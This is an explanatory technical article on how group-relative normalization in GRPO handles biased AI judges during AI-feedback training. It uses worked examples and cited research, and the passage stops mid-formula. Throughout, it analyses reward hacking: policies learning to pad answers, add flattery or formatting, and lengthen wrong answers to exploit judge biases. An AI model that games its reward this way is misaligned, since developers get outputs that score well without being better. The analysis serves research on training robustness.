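# Do Relative Judgments Make AI-Feedback Training More Robust to Judge Bias?

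## What are relative judgments, and where do they enter AI-feedback training?

AI-feedback training improves a language model, called the policy, by having another model, called the judge, evaluate its answers in place of a person. The judge is either a general-purpose language model with grading instructions or a reward model, which developers build only to give answers a numerical score. The judge's judgments become rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers use the method mainly for essays, advice, conversation and other work that no program can mark right or wrong.

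Training passes a judge's errors on to the policy. If a judge favors long answers, the policy learns to write longer answers, and its rewards rise whether or not the answers improve, which researchers call reward hacking. One proposed defense is to make the judgments relative, so that an answer's reward depends on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. "Relative" can refer to two separate design choices, which may not have the same effect on a biased judge.

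### From human comparisons to AI judges

AI-feedback training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of these choices to score single answers, and its scores serve as rewards for the policy. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of the human choices with a model's. A language model wrote two responses to each of many prompts about harmful topics, and a model then answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fit a given written principle. A reward model trained on a mixture of these AI choices and human comparisons on helpfulness then supplied the rewards for training the policy.

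Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI labels with human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also tried dropping the separate reward model and having an off-the-shelf language model grade each answer from 1 to 10 during training.

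In statistical terms, AI feedback replaces a human's probability of preferring one answer over another with a model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics, lists two key questions about this replacement: how well the model matches human judgment, and how its bias affects what the policy learns.

Comparing an answer's reward with a group average came from mathematics training, where *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The standard algorithm at the time trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, because a reward of 7 means little without knowing what reward is typical. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average reward of several sampled answers to the same question. The purpose was to save memory and computation, not to correct for judge bias.

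### The training loop

In one step of GRPO with an AI judge, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, choosing words with enough randomness that the answers differ. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while recent work with AI judges often uses 8. The judge evaluates the answers, and each one receives a reward. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, a signed number that determines how far to raise or lower the probability of that answer.

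The update then makes each token (a word or piece of a word) somewhat more likely in its context if its answer had a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative. A clipping rule keeps a single update from moving the policy too far, and some developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The loop repeats with new prompts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,200 of these steps, which took around 120 hours.

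### Three ways to question a judge

Suppose the prompt is "Why do onions make people cry?" and the policy writes three answers:

- **A:** "Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes, and tears wash it out."
- **B:** "What a wonderful question! Onions are a beloved staple of kitchens all over the world, and cutting one releases a gas that irritates the eyes."
- **C:** "Onions are spicy, and spicy things make your eyes water."

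A is right and brief, B is right and padded, and C is wrong.

In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge sees the question with one answer and returns a number, so scoring the three answers takes three separate calls. On a scale from 0 to 9, the judge might give A an 8, B a 7 and C a 3. Liu and colleagues use this scale, but they average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a judge split 60–40 between 8 and 7 yields a reward of 7.6. The averaging matters because whole-number scores often tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the weighted average identified the better answer more accurately than the judge's most likely verdict in 92 of 120 test cases. Absolute scoring is also the usual choice in training. According to *RankBuffer* (2026), most methods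 that reward answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, have the judge score each answer alone.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A common way to turn these verdicts into numbers is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. Among three answers, if A beats B and C, and B beats C, the win rates are 1 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) computes win rates like these one rubric item at a time, with a frozen copy of the policy's starting model as the judge.

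Comparing answers in pairs, however, takes more computation than scoring each one. A group of 8 answers contains 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders, as in the exhaustive version that *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a scoring judge on the same hardware. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train agents to repair software and reduce the 28 comparisons to 20 by pairing answers as in a Swiss-style chess tournament.

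In batch ranking, also called listwise judging, the judge sees several answers in one prompt, often the whole group, and ranks or scores them together. *RankBuffer* turns a complete ranking into evenly spaced rewards from +1 for the best answer to −1 for the worst, so the order A, B, C gives A +1, B 0 and C −1. Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the group together and grades each answer from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. These grades look like absolute scores, but they can depend on the other answers in the group. Adding a much better answer may lower another answer's grade from 4 to 3, even though that answer hasn't changed.

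The three protocols give the same order here, but only the absolute scores show that B came close to A and that C fell far behind both. A pairwise judge can also give some idea of how large these gaps are. For example, Wu and colleagues have theirs label each preference as slight, clear or strong.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO computes the advantage of answer i from its reward r_i and the rewards of the whole group:

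A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) is the group's average reward and std(r) is the standard deviation of its rewards, which measures how widely they spread around that average. Group normalization subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation.

If A, B and C have absolute scores of 8, 7 and 3, the mean is 6 and the differences from it are 2, 1 and −3. The squares of these differences are 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.67, and the square root of that average is 2.16. Dividing each difference by 2.16 gives advantages of +0.93 for A, +0.46 for B and −1.39 for C. The update therefore makes A and B more likely and C less likely. The advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group.

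The same formula applied to the other two sets of rewards gives different advantages for the same three answers:

| Protocol | Rewards for A, B, C | Advantages for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 8, 7, 3 | +0.93, +0.46, −1.39 |
| Pairwise comparison, win rate | 1, 1/2, 0 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Batch ranking, even spacing | +1, 0, −1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |

The absolute scores reinforce B's flattering opening along with its correct explanation, because every token of an answer receives the same advantage. Win rates and ranks neither reinforce nor discourage B, but they would treat any answer ranked second of three the same way, even one nearly as bad as C.

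Some implementations compute the standard deviation with one less than the group size in the denominator, which shrinks all the advantages by the same factor. Most add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. In that case, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often to Wu and colleagues' software agents when the only reward is whether a repair passes its tests, since every repair in a group may fail. Wu and colleagues introduced pairwise judgments to distinguish the better failed repairs from the worse ones.

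### Two places for a comparison

Developers can get relative judgments by asking the judge to compare responses instead of scoring each one. The training algorithm can also make rewards relative through group normalization, which measures each reward against the rest of the group. Developers can use either method without the other.

In absolute scoring with GRPO, the judge scores each answer separately, and answers are compared only when GRPO measures each score against the group's average. B's score of 7 gets a positive advantage in a group that averages 6, but would get a negative one in a group that averages 8. Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments work this way.

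*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse. Its algorithm picks one answer at random from the group as a reference, and a pairwise judge compares the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it does not. The algorithm uses this number directly as the advantage, without averaging or dividing. If B is the reference, A gets +1 and C gets −1.

In the grading shortcut that Lee and colleagues tried, the judge scores one answer at a time, and that score is the reward. A separate value network estimates the expected reward, which GRPO would estimate from a group of answers. The shortcut therefore uses neither form of relative judgment.

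Liu and colleagues also tested a design with both. They kept GRPO and groups of 8, but replaced the 0–9 judge with a pairwise one and used win rates as rewards. This changed the judge's question without changing the arithmetic, so the two are separable. They also partly overlap, because win rates carry no information about the group's overall quality even before GRPO subtracts the mean. Each comparison produces exactly one win, so the win rates in a group always average 1/2, however good or bad the answers are. (Liu and colleagues give this constant as zero, which is true only after the mean is subtracted.)

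A reward model trained on comparisons still does absolute scoring while the policy trains. It scores one answer at a time, and the comparisons it learned from were made earlier, on other answers. *DeepSeekMath* points out that group-relative advantages suit such models well, because the models' training data consist of comparisons between answers to the same question.

Group normalization adjusts the rewards after a biased judge has made its errors, while changing the question the judge is asked can reduce or worsen the errors themselves.

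### Four kinds of judge error

A shared offset is an error that is the same for every answer in a group. For example, a teacher in a good mood might mark every essay in a pile one point too high. An AI judge might likewise score all three onion answers too high, then be strict with the answers to the next prompt. *RankBuffer* gives this kind of drift as a reason to distrust absolute scores, which can shift between prompts, rubrics and stages of training.

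Answer-dependent bias varies with some feature of the answer, as when a teacher gives extra marks for length. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) call the length version verbosity bias, in which the judge favors the longer answer even when it is less clear or less accurate. The direction can differ between judges. Of the five that *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared, three favored padded answers, one leaned toward the shorter version and one was close to neutral. If all the answers in a group are equally long, a preference for length adds the same amount to each, so it is a shared offset within that group.

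Order bias, or position bias, is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues show an example in which GPT-4 preferred one of two answers for its detail, then preferred the other when their order was swapped. The direction of this bias also varies. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned toward the first answer, while their own judge, early in its training, leaned toward the second. A judge that sees only one answer at a time can't have this bias.

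Random noise is whatever changes when the same judge evaluates the same answer again, as when a teacher gives an essay a 7 on Monday and an 8 on Tuesday. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) measured this noise by using the same judge to assign rewards four times to 8 answers for each of 500 prompts. The average variance of an answer's reward was 0.026 when the judge scored answers separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together. Ranking made the judge more consistent but not necessarily less biased, since a judge that always picked the longest answer would also have no variance.

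For absolute scoring, these errors fit into one line:

r_i = q_i + c + b_i + e_i

The algorithm receives only the reward r_i, which is the sum of the answer's true quality q_i, the shared offset c, the answer-dependent bias b_i and the noise e_i. The offset has no subscript because it is the same for the whole group. When the judge sees several answers at once, order bias adds a term that depends on the answer's position. In the onion example, B's 7 might consist of a true quality of 5, one point of general leniency and one point for its length and warm tone, with no noise. A and C might have true qualities of 7 and 2, which the same leniency raises to 8 and 3.

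## Which judge errors does subtracting the group average remove?

When GRPO subtracts a group's average reward, it removes the part of the judge's error that all the answers in the group share. The rest of the error stays. To work out which biases fall into which part, it helps to write the answer-dependent bias b_i as a product, b·z_i. Here z_i measures some feature of the answer, such as its length in words, and b is the number of points the judge adds per unit of that feature. The absolute score of answer i to prompt x is then

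r_i = q_i + c(x) + b·z_i + e_i

The shared offset is now c(x) because it can change from one prompt to the next. The other terms are as before. Modeling a judge with several biases would require a separate product for each.

### What cancels and what stays

The group's average score is mean(q) + c(x) + b·mean(z) + mean(e). Subtracting it from the score of answer i gives

r_i − mean(r) = (q_i − mean(q)) + b·(z_i − mean(z)) + (e_i − mean(e))

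The offset appears in both the score and the average, so it cancels. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't reintroduce it, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change their spread. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the whole GRPO formula. The other three terms remain, each with its own group average subtracted.

Suppose the policy writes four answers with true qualities of 5, 6, 7 and 6. A lenient judge adds 2 points to every answer. Another judge instead adds 0.01 points per word.

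| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Length in words | 300 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Lenient judge's score | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Resulting advantage | −1.41 | 0 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Length-biased judge's score | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Resulting advantage | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | +1.41 |

The lenient judge produces the same advantages as the true qualities would. With the length-biased judge, Answer 4, which is middling and padded, gets the strongest encouragement. Answer 3, the best of the four, gets none, and neither does Answer 1, the worst. The update discourages Answer 2, although it is as good as Answer 4 and a third as long.

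The two judges inflate scores by the same amount on average. The length-biased judge adds 3 points to the long answers and 1 point to the short ones, for an average of 2. Subtracting the group average removes those 2 points and leaves a 1-point bonus for each long answer and a 1-point penalty for each short one.

A bias reverses the order of two answers when the points it adds to the worse one exceed the gap in quality. Here, Answer 4 gains two points for its 200 extra words, while Answer 3 is only one point better. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of reward models that learn from human comparisons, derives the same condition for people's habitual preferences, such as those for familiar formats or concise answers.

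Subtracting the group average also leaves most of the random noise in the judge's scores. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, a group of 8 keeps seven-eighths of that variance. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the judge's score as the true reward plus an independent random error, and the error left after centering can be large enough to give an answer an advantage of the wrong sign. But noise pushes the policy in different directions, so much of it averages out over many prompts, whereas a length bias pushes the same way in every group where lengths differ.

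### Why a shared offset was already harmless

In the standard case, a lenient judge does no systematic harm to training, even without group subtraction.

Algorithms like GRPO estimate a policy gradient. For each sampled answer, they compute the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make that answer more likely, and multiply this direction by the answer's reward. The direction is ∇log π(y|x), the gradient of the log probability that the policy π gives to answer y. Statisticians call it the score function, though it has nothing to do with the judge's score. If the judge adds a constant c to every reward, the constant's average contribution to the update is

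E[c·∇log π(y|x)] = c·Σ π(y|x)·∇log π(y|x) = c·Σ ∇π(y|x) = c·∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible answers. The last step works because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, however the parameters change. A policy can't make every answer more likely at once, so equal encouragement for all of them moves it nowhere on average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a version of this proof in one line.

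For example, suppose a policy has two possible answers and gives the first 80% of the time. Its single parameter is the log-odds of the first answer, so the score function is +0.2 for the first answer and −0.8 for the second. A judge that adds 2 points to both answers contributes +0.4 to the update when the policy gives the first answer and −1.6 when it gives the second. The policy gives the first answer four times as often, so the contributions average to zero.

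Without subtraction, each update contains a random push of +0.4 or −1.6 unrelated to quality, and the policy needs many samples to average these pushes out. Subtracting the group average removes the offset exactly in every group, which reduces the variance of the updates and can make training faster and steadier. A well-trained value network would have much the same effect without groups, since it would learn to predict the lenient scores.

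The proof requires that the subtracted number not depend on the answer being scored, but a group average includes that answer's own reward. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that this makes almost no difference. Subtracting the full group average gives the same update as subtracting the average of the other answers, multiplied by (G−1)/G, where G is the group size. For a group of 8, the update is 7/8 as large, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

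Han and Hu also write the policy gradient as a covariance between the reward and the score function, which makes it easy to see what a bias does. A constant has no covariance with anything, so the offset disappears. The length term does not. Before any division by the standard deviation, the expected update is proportional to

∇E[q] + b·∇E[z]

This is the gradient of average quality plus b times the gradient of average length. With the length-biased judge, the policy learns as if 100 extra words were worth one point of quality, whether or not the algorithm subtracts a group average. So subtraction alone does not make training more robust to bias. The error it removes was harmless on average, and the length bias still changes what the policy learns.

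*BiasGRPO* (2026) uses GRPO to reduce social bias in language models. After comparing two reward models, it concludes that GRPO is "algorithmically robust" and that group normalization finds a valid direction for training as long as the reward model is "reasonable." That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. A reward model can rank most answers correctly and still add a little to the score for every extra word, and group normalization would not remove that bias toward longer answers.

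### When the baseline argument fails

The proof that offsets are harmless assumes that the sampled answers come from the policy being updated. In practice, they often come from a slightly older copy or from separate text-generation software that computes slightly different probabilities. Algorithms correct for this mismatch by weighting each answer or token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they usually cap or clip the ratios so that a few answers don't dominate the update.

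Han and Hu show that capping breaks the invariance. The weighted score function no longer averages to zero, so adding a constant to every reward can shift the policy. Subtracting the group average restores the invariance by removing the constant before the weighting is applied, so in this case it does protect the policy from a lenient judge.

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study training on answers from a different policy, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They show that shifting the baseline by a constant changes the variance and can also make the policy more cautious about kinds of answers that the data cover thinly. Raising every reward by 2 is the same as lowering the baseline by 2, so a judge's leniency could change what the policy learns if the baseline stayed fixed. A group average rises with the rewards and cancels the change.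 These results are mathematical, and the effect should be small when the policy that writes the answers is nearly identical to the one in training.

The proof also assumes that an answer's reward depends on that answer alone. Absolute scoring meets this condition, but win rates and batch rankings do not, since a new answer in the group can change the others' rewards. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group average in that case changes the objective. An answer gets credit for its own reward, minus a share of whatever it adds to the other answers' rewards.

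Subtracting the group average can also remove a part of the reward that developers want. If two answers form a group and earn a bonus for differing from each other, both receive the same bonus, so the subtraction cancels it. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of people's opinions on survey questions, with a penalty when two answers were identical. With groups of two, GRPO canceled the penalty and the model converged on the majority answer, which raised its squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected version of the algorithm, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group, lowered the error to 0.08.

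Subtracting the group average also removes the group's overall quality. If all four answers to a prompt are excellent, that excellence cancels just as shared leniency does. For absolute scores, this does no harm on average, by the same proof as before.

### Scores that have no zero point

For many reward models, the offset isn't really an error, because there is no correct value for it to depart from. Developers usually train these models on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. It sets the probability that answer i beats answer j to

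P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores of 8 and 7 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of −2 and −3. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the constant.

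The two answers in a training pair normally respond to the same prompt, so the constant, c(x) in the decomposition, can differ for every prompt. Its values come from the network's design and the details of its training, not from the preference data. An answer that scores 8 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 5 on another. For the same reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that an answer is correct.

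Subtracting the group average suits reward models trained on comparisons because it removes a constant, shared by all answers to a prompt, that the training data doesn't determine. But the comparisons do determine the score differences between those answers, and biases can enter there. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a consistent preference for a format or for brevity. A good fit to the comparisons is therefore not evidence that the score differences measure quality.

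Training on differences can also make such a bias worse. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), a reward model picked the better answer in each pair, and two language models then trained on those choices with direct preference optimization, which uses only pairs. Any shared offset had canceled before training began, but in sample answers both models still became wordier and used more bold text and paragraph breaks. These examples illustrate the effect rather than measure it, but they match what the algebra predicts.

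### Which biases are shared?

Whether a bias cancels depends on both the judge and how much the relevant feature varies within a group. The table applies this to some common biases. Entries marked "Reasoning" follow from the decomposition, but none of the works cited here tests them directly.

| Judge error | Does subtraction remove it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency or strictness | Yes, unless scores reach the end of the scale | Proof by Han and colleagues |
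| Dislike of a topic | Yes, if the prompt sets the topic | Reasoning |
| Scale compression | It removes the shift but not the narrower gaps | Reasoning |
| Preference for a model family | Nearly, if one policy wrote every answer; no, if the group includes another model's answer | Reasoning |
| Length and formatting | Only the average bonus | Algebra, with examples from training on pairs |
| Tone | Only the average bonus | Reasoning |

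A judge biased against a topic such as politics will usually mark down every answer to a political question. But if the prompt only asks for a short story, the policy determines the topic, and the bias lowers the scores of political stories relative to the others.

Scale compression occurs when a judge uses only part of its scale. Suppose it scores qualities of 5, 6, 7 and 6 as 7.25, 7.5, 7.75 and 7.5. Subtracting the group average gives −0.25, 0, +0.25 and 0, which preserves the order but shrinks the gaps to a quarter of their proper size. Dividing by the standard deviation as well would remove the effect of the compression in this case.

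A judge has a model-family preference when it favors text from itself or from closely related models. In ordinary GRPO, one policy writes the whole group, so every answer should get about the same bonus, though some may get more because they sound more like the judge's own writing. The bonus is no longer shared when developers add a stronger model's answer to the group, or when they evaluate the finished policy by asking the judge to compare it with another model. A preference that hardly affected training could therefore distort the evaluation.

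Length and tone vary from answer to answer whenever the policy samples with some randomness, and researchers usually study biases related to attributes like these. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as systematically different scores for two inputs that differ only in surface attributes, such as a few added phrases or a sentence saying that someone has carefully revised the answer. This definition covers the errors that subtracting the group average can leave behind, but not a constant error such as adding 2 points to every score.

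Such errors are common. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, most of which concern features of the answer, including length, assertiveness, sycophancy and sentiment. Most judges showed severe bias of many kinds. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, were highly susceptible to several. The tests measured changes in judgments, not the effects of training on them. They therefore show that b is often far from zero, but not how much a policy would exploit it.

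### When leniency reaches the top of the scale

Leniency cancels only if the scale leaves room to add the same amount to every answer's score. On a scale from 0 to 9, a judge can add 2 points to each of the four answers in the first example, giving scores of 7, 8, 9 and 8. Adding 3 points would raise the best answer to 10, so its score is capped at 9. The scores become 8, 9, 9 and 9, and the advantages become −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 and +0.58. The update now encourages the best answer and the two middling ones equally. With 4 points of leniency, all four answers score 9, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

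The judge would have added 3 points to every answer, but the scale's upper limit lets it add only 2 to the best one, so the shared offset has become a bias that depends on the answer. No later subtraction can restore the missing point, because the scores no longer contain it. A very strict judge can cause the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

Ties at the top score are frequent. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often two language models gave translations the highest possible score on seven test sets. When the judges scored translations one at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum to 28–64% of them, depending on the test set, and DeepSeek-R1 gave it to 19–47%. When the judges saw the candidate translations together, the ranges fell to 22–40% for Gemini and 3–13% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the top scores were presumably deserved, so these figures don't directly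 measure leniency. Yang and colleagues also trained a translation policy with a judge that scored one translation at a time. The rewards climbed close to the maximum early in training and gave little guidance after that.

When the main scores tie, any smaller term in the reward determines the advantages. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem in rewards that combine correctness with extras such as length or format. If every answer in a group is wrong, training may push the policy toward the shortest wrong answer. *EFRame* therefore uses simple right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

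Han and colleagues work out what happens when a judge gives every answer the same score but the reward also has another component. In their system, one model writes a plan for solving a problem, and a second model, which does not change during training, follows the plan to write code. Half of the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests. The other half is a judge's score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan raised the second model's success rate. If the judge gives every plan the same score s, the expected reward for plan i is

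0.5·(1 + s)·p_i − 0.5·s·p_0

where p_i is the success rate with the plan and p_0 is the success rate without one. The second term is the same for every plan, so it cancels. The first ranks the plans by their success rates alone. The judge's score can make the gaps between rewards larger or smaller, but it adds no information about which plan is better.

This came close to happening when Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, as the judge. Of 600 logged scores, 573 were a perfect 1.0. The trained system averaged 51.5% on four coding benchmarks, slightly below the 52.3% it reached with test results as the only reward. With a reward model trained to distinguish good reasoning from flawed versions of it on the same problem, the average rose to 54.9%.

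## What errors does group normalization amplify or add?

Standard GRPO subtracts the group average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division gives prompts a similar influence on training whether the judge's scores for them are widely spread or nearly tied. But when scores are nearly tied, the differences between them may be mostly judge error, which the division enlarges. GRPO also adds distortions that would remain even with a perfect judge, including one that can make bad answers longer.

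### Near-ties become full-size advantages

Suppose the four answers in a group all have a true quality of 5.98 and are 100, 200, 300 and 200 words long. The judge adds 0.02 points per 100 words. In another group, the answers differ in quality and the judge scores them perfectly.

| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, slight length bias | 6.00, 6.02, 6.04, 6.02 | 0.014 | −1.41, 0, +1.41, 0 |
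| Different quality, no bias | 5, 6, 7, 6 | 0.707 | −1.41, 0, +1.41, 0 |

The advantages are identical, so GRPO favors the 300-word answer over the 100-word one as strongly as it favors a score of 7 over a score of 5. Researchers who train image generators call this an "illusory advantage."

Within a group, the division doesn't change the mix of quality and error, because it stretches both by the same factor. What changes is how much the group counts relative to other groups. If quality, length and noise are unrelated, the share of a group's score variance that comes from quality is

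Var(q) / (Var(q) + b²·Var(z) + Var(e))

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the advantages in every group a variance of 1, regardless of how much of the variance in scores comes from true differences in quality. Noise alone can make that share small. *Prioritizing the Best* scored answers repeatedly and found a noise variance of 0.026 when they were scored separately, a standard deviation of about 0.16. With that judge, if the true qualities in a group have a standard deviation below 0.16, more than half of the variance in scores is error.

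Right-or-wrong rewards, which are common in mathematics training, limit this amplification. In a group of 8 answers with rewards of 0 or 1, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, which occurs when one answer's reward differs from the other seven. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges differences about threefold at most, compared with 71-fold in the near-tied group above.

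The small constant that most implementations add to the denominator doesn't help much. Adding 0.0001 to the standard deviation lowers the largest advantage in the near-tied group from 1.41 to 1.40. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, add the constant to the variance, inside the square root, where 0.0001 would lower that advantage to 1.15. Adding 0.1 to the standard deviation would lower the largest advantage to 0.18 in the near-tied group and 1.24 in the other. But to choose such a constant well, a developer would need to know roughly how large the judge's errors are.

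Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide real differences between answers. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyzes a group in which one reward is badly wrong. As that error grows, so does the standard deviation, and the differences among the other answers' advantages shrink toward zero. For example, if a reward model whose scores have no upper limit gives the worst answer in the second group a 25 instead of a 5, the advantages become +1.73, −0.62, −0.49 and −0.62. The best answer then leads the two middling ones by 0.12 instead of 1.41.

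However, the division limits the outlier's own advantage. In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed √(G−1), which is 1.73 for a group of 4 and 2.65 for a group of 8.

### Training without the division

Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the score minus the group average. The largest advantage is then 0.02 in the near-tied group and 1 in the other. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that, without the division, the update size scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, so near-tied groups have little effect.

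This has drawbacks too. The answer with the mistaken score of 25 would get an advantage of +14. Prompts on which the judge compresses its scale would also have less influence on training. The scores alone don't show whether a narrow spread comes from a compressed scale or from answers of nearly equal quality.

Even with a perfect judge, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. If one of 8 answers is right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division roughly triples the differences in reward. If four are right, it is 0.5 and the division only doubles them. Prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves therefore gain weight relative to those it solves about half the time. With judge scores, the prompts whose answers get the most similar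 scores gain the most weight.

### Hard prompts and easy prompts

Another error related to difficulty arises before any division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that group-relative advantages are too low on average for hard prompts, which the policy solves less than half the time, and too high for easy ones. The theorem assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and covers only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because groups with identical rewards produce no update.

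Suppose the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time and GRPO samples groups of 8. A right answer should get an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and a wrong one −0.1. But 43% of the groups contain no right answer, so the theorem leaves them out. The remaining groups have an average reward of 0.176 instead of 0.1, so their advantages are 0.076 too low on average. If the policy solves the prompt 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.076 too high. When the success rate is below 1/8, the error occurs in every remaining group, because one right answer makes the group average at least 1/8. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

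The effect on training is milder than the theorem may suggest. Uniform groups contribute zero to a prompt's average update, so without the division, leaving them out makes the average larger but doesn't change its direction. Yang, Chen and colleagues also note that the group average is unbiased when all groups are included. They report better results on five mathematics benchmarks after reweighting advantages by difficulty, but giving hard prompts more weight could help for other reasons.

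The theorem's assumptions often fail for judge scores. A score averaged over a scale from 0 to 9 isn't binary, and exact ties across a whole group should be rare, so training discards few groups. The theorem does apply directly when the reward is a judge's yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an answer meets a single rubric item.

Yang, Chen and colleagues also prove a version for continuous scores between 0 and 1. It covers only groups in which at least two scores differ by more than some threshold. The advantages are biased whenever this selection changes the expected group average, but the theorem guarantees the direction of the bias only when the judge's expected score is close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.1 and groups of 8, that means at most 0.0125 or at least 0.9875. A very lenient judge could reach the upper range. This bias disappears if training keeps every group.

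### Long bad answers get a smaller penalty per token

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, but it averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Each token of answer i therefore has a weight of A_i/T_i, where T_i is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose a group contains two good and two bad answers, and a perfect judge gives equally good answers the same score:

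| Answer | Advantage | Tokens | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and good | +1 | 100 | +0.010 |
| Long and good | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Short and bad | −1 | 100 | −0.010 |
| Long and bad | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |

The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so these weights apply to whole answers too. GRPO discourages the short bad answer ten times as strongly as the long bad one, so the policy shifts toward longer answers among the bad ones. Among good answers, it shifts toward shorter ones. A more accurate judge wouldn't prevent this, because GRPO applies the weights after the judge has scored the answers.

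"Bad" here means only below the group average. Even if all the answers to a prompt are excellent, the weaker ones get negative advantages, and the weighting still favors the longer answers among them.

In this example, the pushes on the two short answers cancel, so average length need not change at first. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in GRPO for a similar reason, since good and bad answers contribute about equally to each update. It describes a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that computes probability ratios for whole answers instead of single tokens. In GSPO, answers tend to get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low.

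Measurements suggest that the lengthening comes mainly from wrong answers. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a later one on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens while the average right answer stayed at 212, though both the change and the sample are small. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

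The same weighting can also shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to find many objects in an image. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so the weighting pushed the model toward reporting fewer objects.

Length weighting also breaks the proof that a shared offset does no harm on average. If a judge adds c points to every answer and the algorithm doesn't subtract them, their average contribution to the update is

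E[(c/T)·∇log π(y|x)] = c·∇E[1/T]

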